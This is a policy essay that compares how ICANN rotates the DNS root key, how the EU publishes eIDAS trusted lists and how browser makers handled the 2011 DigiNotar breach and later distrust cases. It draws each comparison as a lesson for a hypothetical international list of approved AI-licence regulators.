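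ICANN planned to replace the root key for the first time on 11 October 2017. Some resolvers report which root keys they have installed, and shortly before that date the reports suggested that not all of them had installed the new one. ICANN's *The Recent KSK Rollover* (2018) refers to "confusing signals". Verisign supported a postponement, arguing in CircleID's *A Closer Look at Postponing of Root Zone KSK Rollover Decision* (2017) that there was no urgent security need for a change. ICANN could wait because nobody had stolen the old key.

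ICANN made the switch exactly a year late, on 11 October 2018. Four days later, its *First Root KSK Rollover Successfully Completed* (2018) reported minimal disruption, with the few problems far below the level that the community had agreed would justify going back to the old key.

For the second replacement, IANA generated a new key in April 2023, but then had to change to a new type of hardware module and abandoned that key for another, which it generated in April 2024. The 2024 key appeared in the root zone on 11 January 2025. By July 2026, according to ICANN, more than 95% of the resolvers that report their keys had accepted it. The figure does not show how many people depend on the remaining few per cent.

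The switch to the new key took place on 11 October 2026. *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), from JPRS, which runs Japan's .jp domain, reports that ICANN announced on 15 October that the switch had gone as planned. ICANN also said that some systems had reportedly been affected and that it was assessing those reports. Four days is too short for a full account of the damage, and ICANN was assessing a change it had made itself. IANA's *Trust Anchors and Rollovers* schedules the old key to be revoked on 11 January 2027 and removed on 22 March.

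The new key had been public for 21 months before it was used to sign anything, which would be far too long to wait after a theft. The gradual method would also be unsafe after a theft, because the thief could sign announcements of new keys too. IANA now intends to replace the key about every three years and to publish each successor roughly two years before it is needed, so that resolvers would already accept a spare. For about a year in each cycle there would still be no spare, and a theft during that time would force administrators and software makers to install a new key themselves.

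A list keeper for AI licences would find it easier than ICANN does to check who had installed a new key. Anyone can run a resolver without telling ICANN, but a licensing scheme would have a register of large data centres, so the list keeper could ask each operator to confirm.

### Custody of the key and authority over the entries

The people who guard the key do not decide what goes into the root zone. Suppose ICANN wrongly transferred a country's top-level domain to a new operator. Verisign would change the entry and sign it with the zone-signing key. At the next ceremony the officers would see Verisign's public keys and nothing about the country. An officer who had read about the case could not reject that one entry. He could only refuse to take part, which would mean withholding his card from the signing of keys used for the whole root zone.

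Authority over the entries has changed hands without a change of key. DNSSEC Deployment's *Root zone KSK practice statement issued* (2010) described ICANN as providing the signing service "on behalf of the U.S. Department of Commerce". *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (Ljunggren, Okubo and colleagues, 2010) set out the first rules for the key, which were written to meet the department's requirements. The department also approved each change to the root zone before Verisign published it. A country in a dispute with the US government had some reason to worry about this, even if the approvals were routine.

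The US government gave up its role in 2016, in the IANA stewardship transition. The plan came from the people who use and run the system. ICANN's *IANA Stewardship Transition Coordination Group Members* lists 30 people from 13 communities, including operators of national domains, internet users and governments. Oversight passed to ICANN and these communities, and no government took over the department's power of approval.

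Opponents in the United States, including Senator Ted Cruz, feared that China, Russia and other authoritarian states would gain influence over ICANN and use it to censor the internet. The root zone is poorly suited to censorship, because its entries cover whole top-level domains. A government that captured it could cut off .com or hand it to a new operator, but could not use the root zone to delete a single newspaper's address. The more general worry, that a body answerable to many parties might be captured by some of them, was reasonable. At ICANN's annual meeting in October 2026, its chair, Tripti Sinha, said the tenth anniversary showed how the model had "endured technological and geopolitical change" (ICANN, 2026). She was speaking for the organisation that gained the authority, so her judgement needs independent support.

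The ceremonies could not have settled this argument, because recordings from before and after the transition would show the same procedure, even though a different body now had final authority over the entries. The 2010 root key remained in use until October 2018, two years after the government gave up its role, and many of the original officers were still serving.

Both sites also remain in the United States, so an officer from Zimbabwe can attend only if the American authorities let her into the country, and an American court or agency could try to seize the equipment. If it succeeded, ICANN could generate a new key elsewhere, but the key would be useless until resolvers installed it, so the companies that write and run the resolver software would in effect choose the root.

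A root key for AI licences could be protected in the same way. Sealed modules, outside officers and published recordings would give data-centre operators good reason to believe that nobody had stolen the key or secretly added country B's regulator to the trusted list. The officers could also check that the list keeper had decided to admit the regulator, but they could not tell from the signing request whether it belonged on the list. The people who guard the keys for the EU's central list have the same limitation.

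## How the EU lists its accepted issuers

Each European Union member state decides which companies on its territory may issue the certificates that people need for the most secure kind of electronic signature, and publishes a signed "trusted list" of those companies. The European Commission publishes a central List of Trusted Lists, which gives the address of each national list and the certificates for checking its signature.

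The rules come from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 910/2014 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014), known as eIDAS. It has applied since July 2016, and the EU revised it in 2024. A company that issues certificates, or offers related services such as time stamps, is a trust service provider. It becomes a qualified provider if it meets stricter requirements and a national authority approves it. Someone with a certificate from a qualified provider, and an approved device to protect the private key, can make a qualified electronic signature. This has the same legal effect as a handwritten signature, and every member state must recognise it. *Trusted Lists* (2018), a presentation published by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, reports 143 providers of qualified certificates for signatures in 27 countries.

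### From an audit to a place on the list

A company in Luxembourg that wants to issue qualified certificates first hires a conformity assessment body, an independent firm of auditors. According to *Digital Trust Process*, a guide from Luxembourg's supervisory body, ILNAS, the auditors need accreditation from a member state's national accreditation body. They check that the company verifies each customer's identity, employs competent staff, protects its systems, can pay for damage it causes and has a plan for closing down in an orderly way.

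The company sends the auditors' report to the supervisory body, which must verify for itself that the company complies. The supervisory body also asks the national cybersecurity authority to check the company's security. If the results are satisfactory, the supervisory body grants qualified status, normally within three months, and the list keeper adds the company to the national trusted list. In Luxembourg, ILNAS is both the supervisory body and the list keeper.

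The company may not issue its first qualified certificate until its entry appears on the national list. *Trusted Lists* (Delos, 2019) calls the list "constitutive", meaning that the entry makes a company a qualified provider. Before eIDAS, the national lists only provided information. Now a relying party never has to weigh a company's approval letter against its absence from the list. Under a similar rule for AI licences, a data-centre operator would not have to judge country B's own evidence that the list keeper had accepted that country's regulator.

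The provider then pays for a new audit at least every 24 months, and must give the report to the supervisory body within three working days. It must also report serious security breaches within 24 hours. The supervisory body can ask to observe a planned audit, or order an extra one at any time. It may need these powers because the provider pays the auditors who examine it.

In 2019 the EU had no common method for the audits either. Delos found as many methods as there were accredited audit firms, and called for more harmonisation and accountability. A company on one national list could therefore have passed an easier audit than a company on another. The Commission published rules on accreditation, audit methods and reports in October 2025, according to Biometric Update's *EU publishes three new implementing acts for EUDI Wallet*.

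### Checking one signature

Suppose a Finnish company receives a contract with a qualified signature from a supplier in Luxembourg. The Finnish company's software starts with the contract and works upwards:

1. It checks the signature on the contract with the public key in the supplier's certificate.
2. It checks the provider's signature on that certificate, and looks for a statement in the certificate that it is qualified.
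3. It finds the provider's key on Luxembourg's trusted list. The entry must cover certificates for signatures, and the provider must have had the status "granted" when the supplier signed.
4. It checks the signature on Luxembourg's list with a certificate from the List of Trusted Lists.
5. It checks the signature on the List of Trusted Lists with one of the certificates that the Commission has published in the Official Journal, the EU's gazette.

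If a certificate and the national list conflict, the list prevails. A provider can write "qualified" in any certificate, but software should reject the claim unless the list supports it. Each national list also has an expiry date, so software can recognise an outdated copy.

The chain ends at the EU's Official Journal, where the Commission published a notice in August 2019 with the web address of the List of Trusted Lists and eight certificates for checking it (Amtsblatt der Europäischen Union, *Mitteilungen und Bekanntmachungen*, 2019, German edition). The notice includes a fingerprint of each certificate so that software makers can check that they have installed the right ones. Software accepts a list signed with any one of the eight keys, so the Commission could lose a key and still sign, but a thief would need only one key to forge a list. By contrast, IANA needs three officers' cards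 to use the root key of the domain name system.

The Commission's staff sign a file of addresses and certificates from the member states, which contains nothing about how carefully ILNAS examined a provider.

### How the Commission changes its keys

The European Commission replaces its signing certificates from time to time, and software must be able to accept the new ones without accepting forged ones. The Commission's *LOTL Pivot Mechanism Explanation* describes how archived copies of the list, called pivots, make this possible. In its worked example, software initially accepts certificates C2, C4 and C5, and the Commission wants to replace C2 and C5 with C6 and C7.

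1. The Commission publishes list number 1010, which names C4, C6 and C7 as the new set. It signs this list with C4, which software already accepts.
2. It archives list 1010 as a pivot and includes the archive's address in the lists that follow.
3. For 15 days it uses neither the new certificates nor the ones it has removed. That leaves C4, which belongs to both sets, so software accepts the lists whether or not it has processed the change.
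4. After the 15 days the Commission may use the new certificates. It signs list 1018 with C6.

A computer that was offline for a year can find the current certificates by itself. It checks the oldest pivot against the certificates in the Official Journal, then each later pivot against the certificates that the previous one announced. A DNS resolver that was offline throughout a change of root key cannot do this, so somebody has to give it the new key. This helps to explain why the Commission can manage with 15 days' notice, while ICANN published its latest root key 21 months before using it.

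To stop the archive from growing forever, the Commission can publish a new notice in the Official Journal that contains the current certificates. Software can start from either notice for at least 15 days, after which the Commission removes the old pivots. If a software maker ignores the new notice, its program may no longer be able to verify the list. Format changes carry a similar risk, and before a recent one the Commission warned that programs without an upgrade might be unable to read or validate the lists.

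As with the DNS root key, the gradual method would be unsafe if a key were stolen, because the thief could announce his own certificates. For emergencies, the 2019 notice lets the Commission replace all the certificates at once, without warning, by publishing another notice. Software makers would then have to install the new certificates themselves.

### Why withdrawn providers stay on the list

When a provider loses its qualified status, the list keeper changes its status to "withdrawn" from a stated date and keeps the earlier status in the entry. Suppose two companies sign a contract on 1 March, the provider that issued their certificates loses its status on 1 June, and the companies go to court in October. Under eIDAS, the court must check whether the signatures met the requirements at the time of signing. The entry shows that the provider was qualified on 1 March, so the withdrawal does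 not affect the contract. If the list keeper had deleted the entry, the court's software could not distinguish this provider from a company that had never qualified.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2025/2164* (2025) makes a certificate's qualified status at any given moment depend on the provider's status at that moment. If a provider lost its qualified status on 1 June, signatures made with its certificates on a July contract would not be qualified, even if the signers had obtained the certificates in January. This is stricter than a cut-off date, which would reject only certificates issued after 1 June and let customers keep making qualified signatures with their old ones until these expired.

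The rule depends on knowing when somebody signed. A signer could set his computer's clock back to May and make a July signature look valid. A qualified time stamp from another provider is evidence that the document existed at a certain time. Without one, the other party to the contract may struggle to prove the date.

The history also contains only what the supervisory body knew and did. If the provider stopped checking identities in January and the supervisory body noticed in June, the list would still show "granted" for those five months. Revoking the bad certificates would not invalidate them for that period either, because under eIDAS a certificate loses its validity from the moment of revocation. A list keeper can mark an identified group of certificates as "NotQualified", but the Commission intends such markers mainly for certificates with missing or unclear data.

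Whoever keeps an AI list would also need to keep a history of each regulator's status. Without it, an importer could not establish that B's regulator was in good standing when it licensed a model two years earlier. The countries would still need a separate rule on whether a run already under way should stop when B loses its status.

### How a provider loses its status

A supervisory body that finds a failure must require the provider to correct it, with a deadline where appropriate. If the provider does not correct it, and the extent, duration and consequences of the failure justify withdrawal, the supervisory body must withdraw the provider's status. It can also withdraw the status of only one service.

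The national cybersecurity authority or the data protection authority may also tell the supervisory body that a provider has broken the rules it enforces. If the failure is serious enough, the supervisory body must again withdraw the provider's status, but here eIDAS does not require it to set a deadline for fixing the failure first. After any withdrawal, it informs the provider and the list keeper. A company can also face a fine, and states must set the maximum at no less than €5 million or 1% of the company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

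Malta has used the power to withdraw qualified status at least twice. *Withdrawn Trust Services*, a page from the Maltese supervisory body, the MCA, records that ANF AC Malta lost its status for three types of certificate on 11 October 2017. On 2 February 2026, eWitness Malta lost its status for two services that preserve signatures and seals. No other qualified provider took over any of the five services.

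The MCA gives no reasons, so a customer cannot tell from the page whether a company broke the rules or left the business. The status on the list does not help, because ETSI, the European standards body that defined it, uses "withdrawn" both for services that lost their status and for services that never received it. ILNAS's *Trusted List* page gives slightly more detail about SeMarket, a provider in Luxembourg under the law that preceded eIDAS. SeMarket had to cease its service because it had stopped complying with the law, and it later closed, but ILNAS does not identify the requirement it broke.

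A data-centre operator would need to know why an AI regulator was withdrawn, because a stolen key and skipped inspections call for different responses. An AI list could state the reasons for every withdrawal, as the FATF does when it lists a country.

### If the national authority is at fault

A national AI regulator would sign licences itself, as an EU provider signs certificates. But like an EU supervisory body, it would be part of a government, which would make it much harder to discipline.

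Suppose B's supervisory body lists a provider that sells certificates in false names. A fraudster buys one and signs a contract in the name of a company in A. The victim can try to prove the fraud and sue the provider, which would have to show that it was neither negligent nor dishonest. A's government can do much less, because it must recognise qualified signatures from B, and eIDAS forbids it to restrict providers from other member states for reasons the regulation covers. Browser makers must recognise qualified website certificates, but they have a limited right to act against particular ones.

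Dropping B's list would be technically easy. The Commission would delete one entry from the List of Trusted Lists and sign the result, and software across the EU would stop accepting every provider in B, including the honest ones. But eIDAS obliges the Commission to publish the information that member states send it, and none of the regulation's provisions on supervision, trusted lists or cooperation allows the Commission to leave out a state whose supervisory body is unfit. In the 2019 notice, the Commission stated that the member states alone are responsible for the content of their lists and disclaimed all liability for them.

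Peer review does not fill the gap. Under eIDAS, member states review one another's electronic identification schemes, which people use to prove who they are online, but not one another's supervision of trust service providers. National accreditation bodies also undergo peer review, as Delos explained. That review gives some protection, because B's supervisory body is supposed to have an accredited auditor's report on each provider before listing it. But the reviewers do not check whether the supervisory body reads those reports or how it responds to a bad one.

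A's supervisory body can ask B's to carry out an inspection, take enforcement action or join an investigation. B's body may refuse if the request is disproportionate, falls outside its powers or conflicts with eIDAS. The two can take the matter to a Cooperation Group of national representatives, which the Commission chairs, but the group can only discuss it. These arrangements suit cases where B's body has overlooked a problem or lacks staff, but not cases where it is protecting the provider, because A is then asking it to investigate its own misconduct.

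B's government might also be the one protecting the provider. eIDAS requires the authorities that supervise digital identity wallets, the apps in which people store official documents, to have enough powers and resources to work independently. The matching rule for authorities that supervise trust service providers requires powers and resources but does not mention independence. These authorities report to the Commission every year, but one that lists unfit providers on purpose is unlikely to admit it in its report.

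The remaining option is an infringement proceeding, the general procedure for making a member state obey EU law. The Commission first puts its case to the government in writing. If the government does not comply, the Commission can take it to the EU's Court of Justice. If the Court finds that the state has broken the law and the state ignores the judgment, the Court can later impose financial penalties. The procedure is usually slow, though the Court can order interim measures in urgent cases. The Commission would also have to prove that B had failed in its duties, and one bad listing might only show that B made a mistake. Even after a judgment, it would be up to B to correct its list.

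There is a case for not letting the Commission drop a country's list. Removing a whole country would punish its honest providers and their customers, and a central body with that power might use it in an unrelated political dispute. EU members also share a court, and a government that defies it has a lot to lose. An AI agreement between countries with no common court would have more need of a written, limited power to remove a regulator.

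### Brexit, and the rules for countries outside the EU

The UK's trusted list lost its place in the EU system because EU law stopped applying in the UK at 11 p.m. on 31 December 2020, not because of the quality of British supervision. The duty of mutual recognition covers only member states, so new signatures from British providers no longer counted as qualified in the EU, even if a provider's staff, systems and audit report had not changed. The UK now has its own version of *Regulation (EU) No 910/2014 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, with a supervisory body and a trusted list.

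Signatures from before the deadline should keep their legal effect, since eIDAS tests them as of the time of signing. Software can apply that test only if it can find the provider's old entry. If a list keeper deletes the link to a departing country's list, it hides the history along with the current status. Keeping a link to a final version, with an end date in every entry, would be safer. An AI list would also need different labels for a country that left and a country that lost its place through misconduct, because operators might reasonably let a run finish in the first case but stop it in the second.

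The EU can recognise providers from a non-EU country through an international agreement with that country or through an implementing act, which the Commission adopts after a committee of national representatives votes on it. Either way, the providers must meet the same requirements as qualified providers in the EU, and the country must maintain and publish a trusted list. An agreement must also secure recognition for EU providers in the other country, but eIDAS does not require this for an implementing act. ENISA's presentation proposes comparing the two sides' laws, supervision and technical standards before recognition.

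By September 2019 the EU had recognised no country in this way, although Delos named many candidates, including Ukraine, the United Arab Emirates, Georgia, Argentina and Mexico. He thought the article was not very practical then, and the EU rewrote it in 2024. Many countries outside the EU had already adopted trusted lists by then, so the main obstacle was probably legal rather than technical.

These rules give the EU more control over an outside country than over one of its own members. The EU can examine the country's supervision before recognising its providers. If it recognised them by implementing act, it could presumably repeal the act when that supervision failed. Members of an AI agreement could accept the same terms, so that the list keeper could reverse the decision to recognise any one of them.

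## DigiNotar, 2011

DigiNotar was a Dutch certificate authority (CA) whose customers included websites, notaries and much of the Dutch government. In July 2011 an intruder used its servers to issue at least 531 false certificates, and an attacker used one of them to intercept the traffic of Google's users in Iran. The case became public on 28 August, and browser makers began to reject DigiNotar's certificates within days. The Dutch telecoms regulator supervised only the qualified certificates that DigiNotar issued under the law before eIDAS. It removed the company from its register on 14 September, and DigiNotar went bankrupt six days later.

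### The break-in

Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues reconstructed the attack for the Dutch interior ministry in *Black Tulip* (2012). They worked for Fox-IT, a security company DigiNotar had hired on 30 August 2011, and copied the disks of 265 computer systems.

DigiNotar kept its CA servers in a room protected by a hand scanner, a PIN code and interlocking doors, but the intruder came in over the network. The intruder took over two public web servers on 17 June, moved into the office network, and on 1 July reached the part of the network that held the CA servers. That part had no direct connection to the internet, so the intruder sent traffic through the computers already taken over and worked on the CA servers by remote desktop. The intruder had administrator rights over the Windows domain to which all the CA servers belonged. The intruder first tried to issue a certificate on 2 July and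 first succeeded on 10 July.

DigiNotar kept its private keys in a hardware security module that, unlike IANA's modules, was on a network. The intruder did not need to copy the keys, because once an employee had inserted a smart card and typed a PIN, the module would sign whatever the CA servers sent it. The servers were signing revocation lists automatically, so DigiNotar had evidently left many keys active. For relying parties, the effect was the same as if the intruder had stolen the keys.

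DigiNotar discovered the false certificates on 19 July, after staff repaired a routine check that compared issued certificates with the office records. The next morning its servers produced another 124. DigiNotar said these were copies, and that it had already taken steps to keep them from getting out. It revoked the false certificates it could find, consulted a security firm, and by the end of July believed it had contained the incident. But it had missed a certificate covering every address that ends in google.com. Its serial number appeared on DigiNotar's servers only in a deleted database file.

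Large-scale use of the false Google certificate began on 4 August. Hoogstraaten and colleagues thought the attacker had most likely planted false addresses in the DNS servers that Iranian users relied on. A browser trying to reach Google would then connect to the attacker's server, receive the false certificate and accept it. The attacker could read the user's e-mail, steal the password and use the mailbox to reset passwords on other sites. Google's Chrome browser exposed the interception because it made an extra check on Google's own certificates. On 28 August a Gmail user in Iran posted Chrome's warning on a Google help forum, and DigiNotar revoked the certificate the next day.

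The usual estimate of 300,000 victims comes from DigiNotar's online status service, which browsers can use to check whether a certificate is still valid. The service received requests about the Google certificate from 298,140 internet addresses. About 95% of the requests came from Iran, and most of the other addresses that the investigators sampled belonged to services that disguise a user's location. Hoogstraaten and colleagues called the count a very rough approximation of the number of users. Several people can share an address, one person can use several, and older browsers such as Internet Explorer 6 never used the service.

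### Why revoking the false certificates was not enough

A CA revokes a certificate by its serial number, but DigiNotar's logs did not record serial numbers. For 198 of the 531 false certificates, the investigators found a log entry but no certificate, so nobody could tell which serial numbers to revoke. On 1 September, on Fox-IT's advice, DigiNotar changed its status service to return "revoked" for any serial number missing from the company's office records. Until then, the service had returned "good" for the Google certificate and for eight other serial numbers that matched no known certificate.

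The change protected only people whose software queried the service and acted on the response. ENISA's *Operation Black Tulip* pointed out that browsers often did not query it, or gave no clear warning when the check failed. An attacker who controls a user's connection can also block the query.

The figure of 531 is a minimum. The investigators recognised these certificates by their conspicuous names, which included www.cia.gov, www.facebook.com and addons.mozilla.org. A false certificate in the name of an ordinary Dutch firm would have looked like normal business. The intruder had taken over all eight CA servers, which also stored the logs, and someone had tampered with the logs and deleted database records. Although a suspicious entry was some evidence of a false certificate, a clean log therefore could not rule one out.

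The intruder may also have been able to make certificates with the same serial numbers and dates as genuine ones, differing only in the public key. The new status service would have approved these copies because their serial numbers were in the office records. Browsers could not safely have rejected only the certificates dated after a cut-off, because false ones could be backdated. Hoogstraaten and colleagues concluded that nobody could rely on any certificate from the affected CAs, including those DigiNotar had issued properly before the break-in.

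They made an exception for a CA that DigiNotar ran for card payments in shops. The intruder had reached its server too, but the smart card that activated its key had reportedly been in a vault throughout. DigiNotar had no record of when its staff had used the other cards. A paper register of card use might have cleared some of the other CAs, and an AI regulator could keep one cheaply. If an intruder got into the regulator's systems, the register might show that the key had been inactive, and earlier licences could remain valid.

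### Mozilla's reasons, and the comparison with Comodo

No higher authority could revoke DigiNotar's own root certificate, so the makers of browsers and operating systems had to act. Mozilla, which develops the Firefox browser, announced DigiNotar's complete and permanent removal in *DigiNotar Removal Follow Up* and gave three reasons. DigiNotar had found and revoked false certificates six weeks earlier without telling Mozilla, although some were for Mozilla's own add-ons site. Nobody knew how many false certificates existed or which sites they covered. Mozilla had also received several reports of people using the certificates in real attacks.

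Rejecting everything DigiNotar had signed was justified because nobody knew how many fraudulent certificates existed, and the attacks made it urgent. DigiNotar's failure to report the break-in matters more to whether it should ever have been allowed back. It could have replaced its servers and keys, but Mozilla would still have had to rely on the same management to report the next break-in.

It is less certain how many people a prompt report would have protected. DigiNotar knew of the intrusion 16 days before the mass interception began, and ENISA thought immediate reporting would have limited the damage considerably. But DigiNotar did not know about the Google certificate, so a list of the false certificates it had found would not have stopped the attack. A report would have helped if it had led browser makers to ask how far the intruder had got, and then to reject DigiNotar as a whole.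 The duty to notify therefore has to cover the break-in itself and apply before the issuer has worked out what the intruder did.

Mozilla contrasted DigiNotar with Comodo, a much larger CA that had suffered a similar attack in March 2011. Comodo detected the false certificates, contained the problem and told Mozilla immediately. Mozilla blocked those certificates but continued to accept Comodo as a CA. The same intruder may have carried out both attacks, since Hoogstraaten and colleagues found a message on a DigiNotar server containing a phrase that had also appeared after the Comodo breach.

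Several readers of Mozilla's post thought Comodo had got off lightly. One claimed that Comodo had wrongly issued a certificate for a Mozilla site before and said it had fixed the cause, and that a real fix would have prevented the later incident. Another replied that removing a CA that had admitted its mistake would teach the others to keep quiet. The reply is persuasive, but leniency encourages honesty only if concealment is likely to fail. DigiNotar's concealment might have lasted much longer if the man in Iran had been using a different browser.

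Comodo's size may also explain why it was not removed. According to ENISA, Comodo had roughly a quarter of the world market for website certificates, and rejecting it would have had such serious consequences that it was arguably "too large to fail". The two cases don't show which factor was decisive, because Comodo was more open than DigiNotar, had contained its breach and was also far bigger. A small CA that reported a breach at once, or a large one that hid it, would be a better test. Members of an AI agreement would also be suspected of favouring size if they removed a small country's regulator but only warned the regulator of a country with most of the world's data centres.

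### The Dutch government's requests

DigiNotar also issued certificates to public bodies for PKIoverheid, the Dutch government's own certificate system. The Dutch state had its own root in the browsers and had certified DigiNotar to issue certificates under it, so these certificates did not depend on DigiNotar's root. Dutch citizens needed them to log in to government services, and officials used them to register vehicles and property.

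The Dutch government's computer emergency team told Mozilla that DigiNotar issued these certificates separately from the rest and that, in its assessment, the intruder had not compromised them. The government asked for an exemption, and Mozilla agreed. In *Remove the exemptions for the Staat der Nederlanden root*, a Mozilla developer who signed as gerv then noted that the state had two roots in Firefox and the exemption covered only one, so some government sites had stopped working. His colleagues wrote a patch to widen the exemption. One developer disliked a code comment that read "By request of the Dutch government" because it suggested that Mozilla had given in to pressure. Another participant said that DigiNotar was using the exemption as a "revolving door".

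The assurance lasted only a few days. On Friday 2 September Fox-IT's preliminary investigation indicated that the intruder had also breached the server that issued the government certificates. Two ministers wrote in a letter, which the lower house of parliament published as *Informatie- en communicatietechnologie (ICT)* (Tweede Kamer, 2011), that the cabinet had received unmistakable signs of the problem that day. On 3 September the government publicly withdrew its trust in DigiNotar, and the company's board appointed a director to run it on behalf of the state. Mozilla dropped the exemption and prepared a new version of Firefox for the following Tuesday.

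The exemption protected Dutch public services and the people who used them, but it left Firefox users everywhere exposed to false certificates. Browsers then accepted a certificate for any website from any of the roughly 600 CAs they recognised. If the intruder had used DigiNotar's government CA to make a false certificate for a foreign bank or e-mail service, Firefox would have accepted it in Tehran as well as in The Hague. The investigators never identified such a certificate, but they found two unexplained serial numbers on the government CA's server and a gap of about eight hours in its log.

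The government was also far from independent when it gave this assurance. It was DigiNotar's customer, it had certified DigiNotar under its own root, and its services would fail if Mozilla refused the exemption. One reader complained that Mozilla had not explained why it believed the government. Mozilla could at least have asked for the evidence that the systems were separate.

Microsoft handled a similar request differently. It had removed two DigiNotar roots from its list on 29 August, and every false certificate it had been told about depended on one of them. The removal protected users of Windows Vista and later, but Microsoft was still working on protection for Windows XP and Server 2003. It was also preparing an update to block all of DigiNotar's CAs. In *More on Microsoft’s response to the DigiNotar compromise*, Forstrom (2011) announced that Microsoft would release the update worldwide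 but delay it in the Netherlands for a week, at the Dutch government's explicit request, so that the government could replace its certificates. Dutch users could install the update themselves in the meantime.

In *Dutch govt and diginotar refuse to revoke compromised CA certs via OCSP*, a Dutch user who signed as ebosman accused the government of putting Dutch automated systems before the safety of Iranians. He proposed that Mozilla remove the Dutch state's own root unless the government did everything it could to prevent attacks. He had assumed that DigiNotar's status service would go on approving unknown certificates, but corrected himself when he learned of the change made on 1 September. His criticism also does not fit Microsoft's delay very well, because users in Iran could get the update at once. The delay exposed Windows users in the Netherlands, who also depended on the services it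 kept running. Users of Vista or later were already protected against the known false certificates, but users of older versions were exposed to them unless they installed the update themselves.

The week's delay seems to have helped. In a later letter in the records of the Tweede Kamer, the government reported that the update caused only limited disruption, because critical systems that exchange data automatically had new certificates or adequate fallbacks. A few municipalities had trouble with their online service counters, and some organisations blocked the update by hand to gain more time. But the government was describing the results of its own request, and nobody can know what would have happened without the delay.

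Microsoft's arrangement is the better one for a list keeper to copy. It had an end date, applied only in the country that asked for it, and left users there free to refuse it. Confining the risk to one country would be harder under an AI agreement, because a dangerous model trained during a one-week grace period could do harm in other countries.

### The regulator and the bankruptcy

The Dutch telecoms regulator, OPTA, could act only on DigiNotar's qualified certificates, which notaries and bailiffs used to sign documents for the land register, and had no authority over website certificates. On 31 August it asked DigiNotar for Fox-IT's findings. It did not get them by its deadline, and obtained the interim report from Fox-IT on 5 September. Two days later it told DigiNotar that it intended to end the company's registration and gave it two days to respond. OPTA decided to end the registration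 on 13 September, and it ended at noon the next day.

About 4,200 qualified certificates were in circulation, according to Threatpost's *Dutch Regulator Bars DigiNotar From Issuing Qualified Certificates*. OPTA's *Besluit beëindiging registratie certificatiedienstverlener* (2011) gave DigiNotar up to two weeks to carry out the resulting duties, including revoking the certificates. Professional bodies of notaries and bailiffs went to court to keep their members' certificates working until replacements arrived. According to another government letter to the Tweede Kamer, the bodies had introduced emergency checks they considered sufficient, but OPTA was no longer willing or able to answer for possible misuse of false certificates. The court rejected the claim on 27 September, and DigiNotar revoked the certificates the next day.

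VASCO, an American security company, had bought DigiNotar in January 2011 and saw little option but to file for its bankruptcy, according to Virus Bulletin's *Diginotar declared bankrupt* (2011). A court granted the petition on 20 September. Even then, DigiNotar's systems could not all stop at once. When most of the remaining certificates were revoked on 1 November, the tax administration kept using its own, taking extra precautions and accepting what it considered a minimal risk.

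The bankruptcy trustee challenged OPTA's decision, and OPTA's *Beslissing op bezwaar beeindiging registratie Diginotar* (2012) records his arguments. He said that OPTA had relied on an interim report by Fox-IT, a company DigiNotar had hired, that the report contained no proof of any false qualified certificate, and that DigiNotar should have had time to fix the problems. He also pointed out that OPTA had allowed two weeks for revoking the certificates but no time for repairs. OPTA replied that it had used only findings that Fox-IT already regarded as established. If Fox-IT had been biased towards its client, the report would have been too favourable to DigiNotar.

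The Rotterdam district court upheld the decision in May 2013 (Rechtbank Rotterdam, 2013). Dutch law let OPTA offer time for repairs only when the reliability of the certificates already issued was not in doubt. If OPTA concluded that it could no longer guarantee their reliability, it had to end the registration. The court also held that OPTA did not need to show that anyone had misused a qualified certificate, because DigiNotar no longer had adequate protection against forgery. The same distinction would work for AI licences: a regulator that files its reports late can be given a deadline to correct the problem, but one that cannot tell its own licences from forgeries should stop issuing them while it investigates.

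The auditors had given no warning. PricewaterhouseCoopers had certified DigiNotar in November 2010 against the European standard for issuers of qualified certificates. Less than a year later, Fox-IT found weak passwords and poor logging, and no antivirus software on the CA servers it examined. When the trustee argued that the auditors had not criticised the shared Windows domain, OPTA answered that a lack of criticism from an auditor does not prove that a security measure is adequate.

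### Whether the browser acted as judge, jury and executioner

Ken Dawber, a reader of Mozilla's post, objected that one organisation had acted as "judge, jury and executioner" without a fair trial. Many of the people it hurt were innocent customers with genuine certificates. He wanted outsiders to judge the case and suggested that another competent authority could take control of DigiNotar's root in the meantime.

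Daniel Veditz, a Mozilla developer, answered that a new manager could not recall the false certificates already in circulation, and that nobody knew enough to block only those. Events supported him, since the certificates were no safer after the state's director took over on 3 September. Veditz also argued that DigiNotar "does not have a right to a trusted root in Mozilla products", that Mozilla's decision affected only Mozilla's users, and that anyone who disagreed could use another browser.

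He was right that a browser maker does not owe every CA a place on its list, but he understated Mozilla's power. A Dutch company with a genuine DigiNotar certificate could not choose its visitors' browsers, and few visitors would have switched browsers to reach its site. Once the other large browser makers had also rejected DigiNotar, it had little left to sell to websites. Mozilla also had a stake, since the intruder had forged certificates for Mozilla's own site.

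Dawber's outside judge did not exist for website certificates, because OPTA supervised only qualified certificates. For those, DigiNotar got notice, a chance to reply, an internal review and an appeal to a court, and the result was the same. OPTA's decision came more than two weeks after the attack became public, and the court's judgment came 20 months after that. Browser makers could not have left their users exposed for that long, but they could have rejected DigiNotar at once and let an outside body review the decision afterwards. If Mozilla had been mistaken, DigiNotar would have had nowhere to appeal, and it was bankrupt within about three weeks.

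Veditz's argument about rights would be weaker in an AI agreement. He acknowledged no promise by Mozilla to DigiNotar, whereas the members of an agreement would have promised to accept country B's licences. B could reasonably demand a hearing, but the other members would need the power to stop accepting its licences before the hearing.

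## Removing an issuer in stages: Symantec, Entrust and Chunghwa Telecom

Browser makers rejected DigiNotar within days because an intruder had used its servers to forge certificates. They removed Symantec in 2017–2018, Entrust in 2024, and Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock in 2025 for repeatedly breaking the rules. None of these later cases involved a break-in, so browser makers had time to warn customers, and from 2024 Google and Mozilla let existing certificates run until they expired.

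### How a root programme works

A root programme is a browser or operating-system maker's rules and procedure for choosing the CAs its software accepts. Google runs one for Chrome, and Mozilla runs one for Firefox. When a CA applies to Mozilla, staff verify its information and then open the application to public discussion. In May 2024, Mozilla had 11 newly received applications and another 12 at the verification stage (Mozilla, 2024).

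An accepted CA must follow the Baseline Requirements, which CAs and browser makers agree on through the CA/Browser Forum. They cover, for example, how to check that a customer controls a domain name. Outside auditors examine the CA every year, and the CA should send the auditors' report to the browser makers within 90 days of the end of the audit period.

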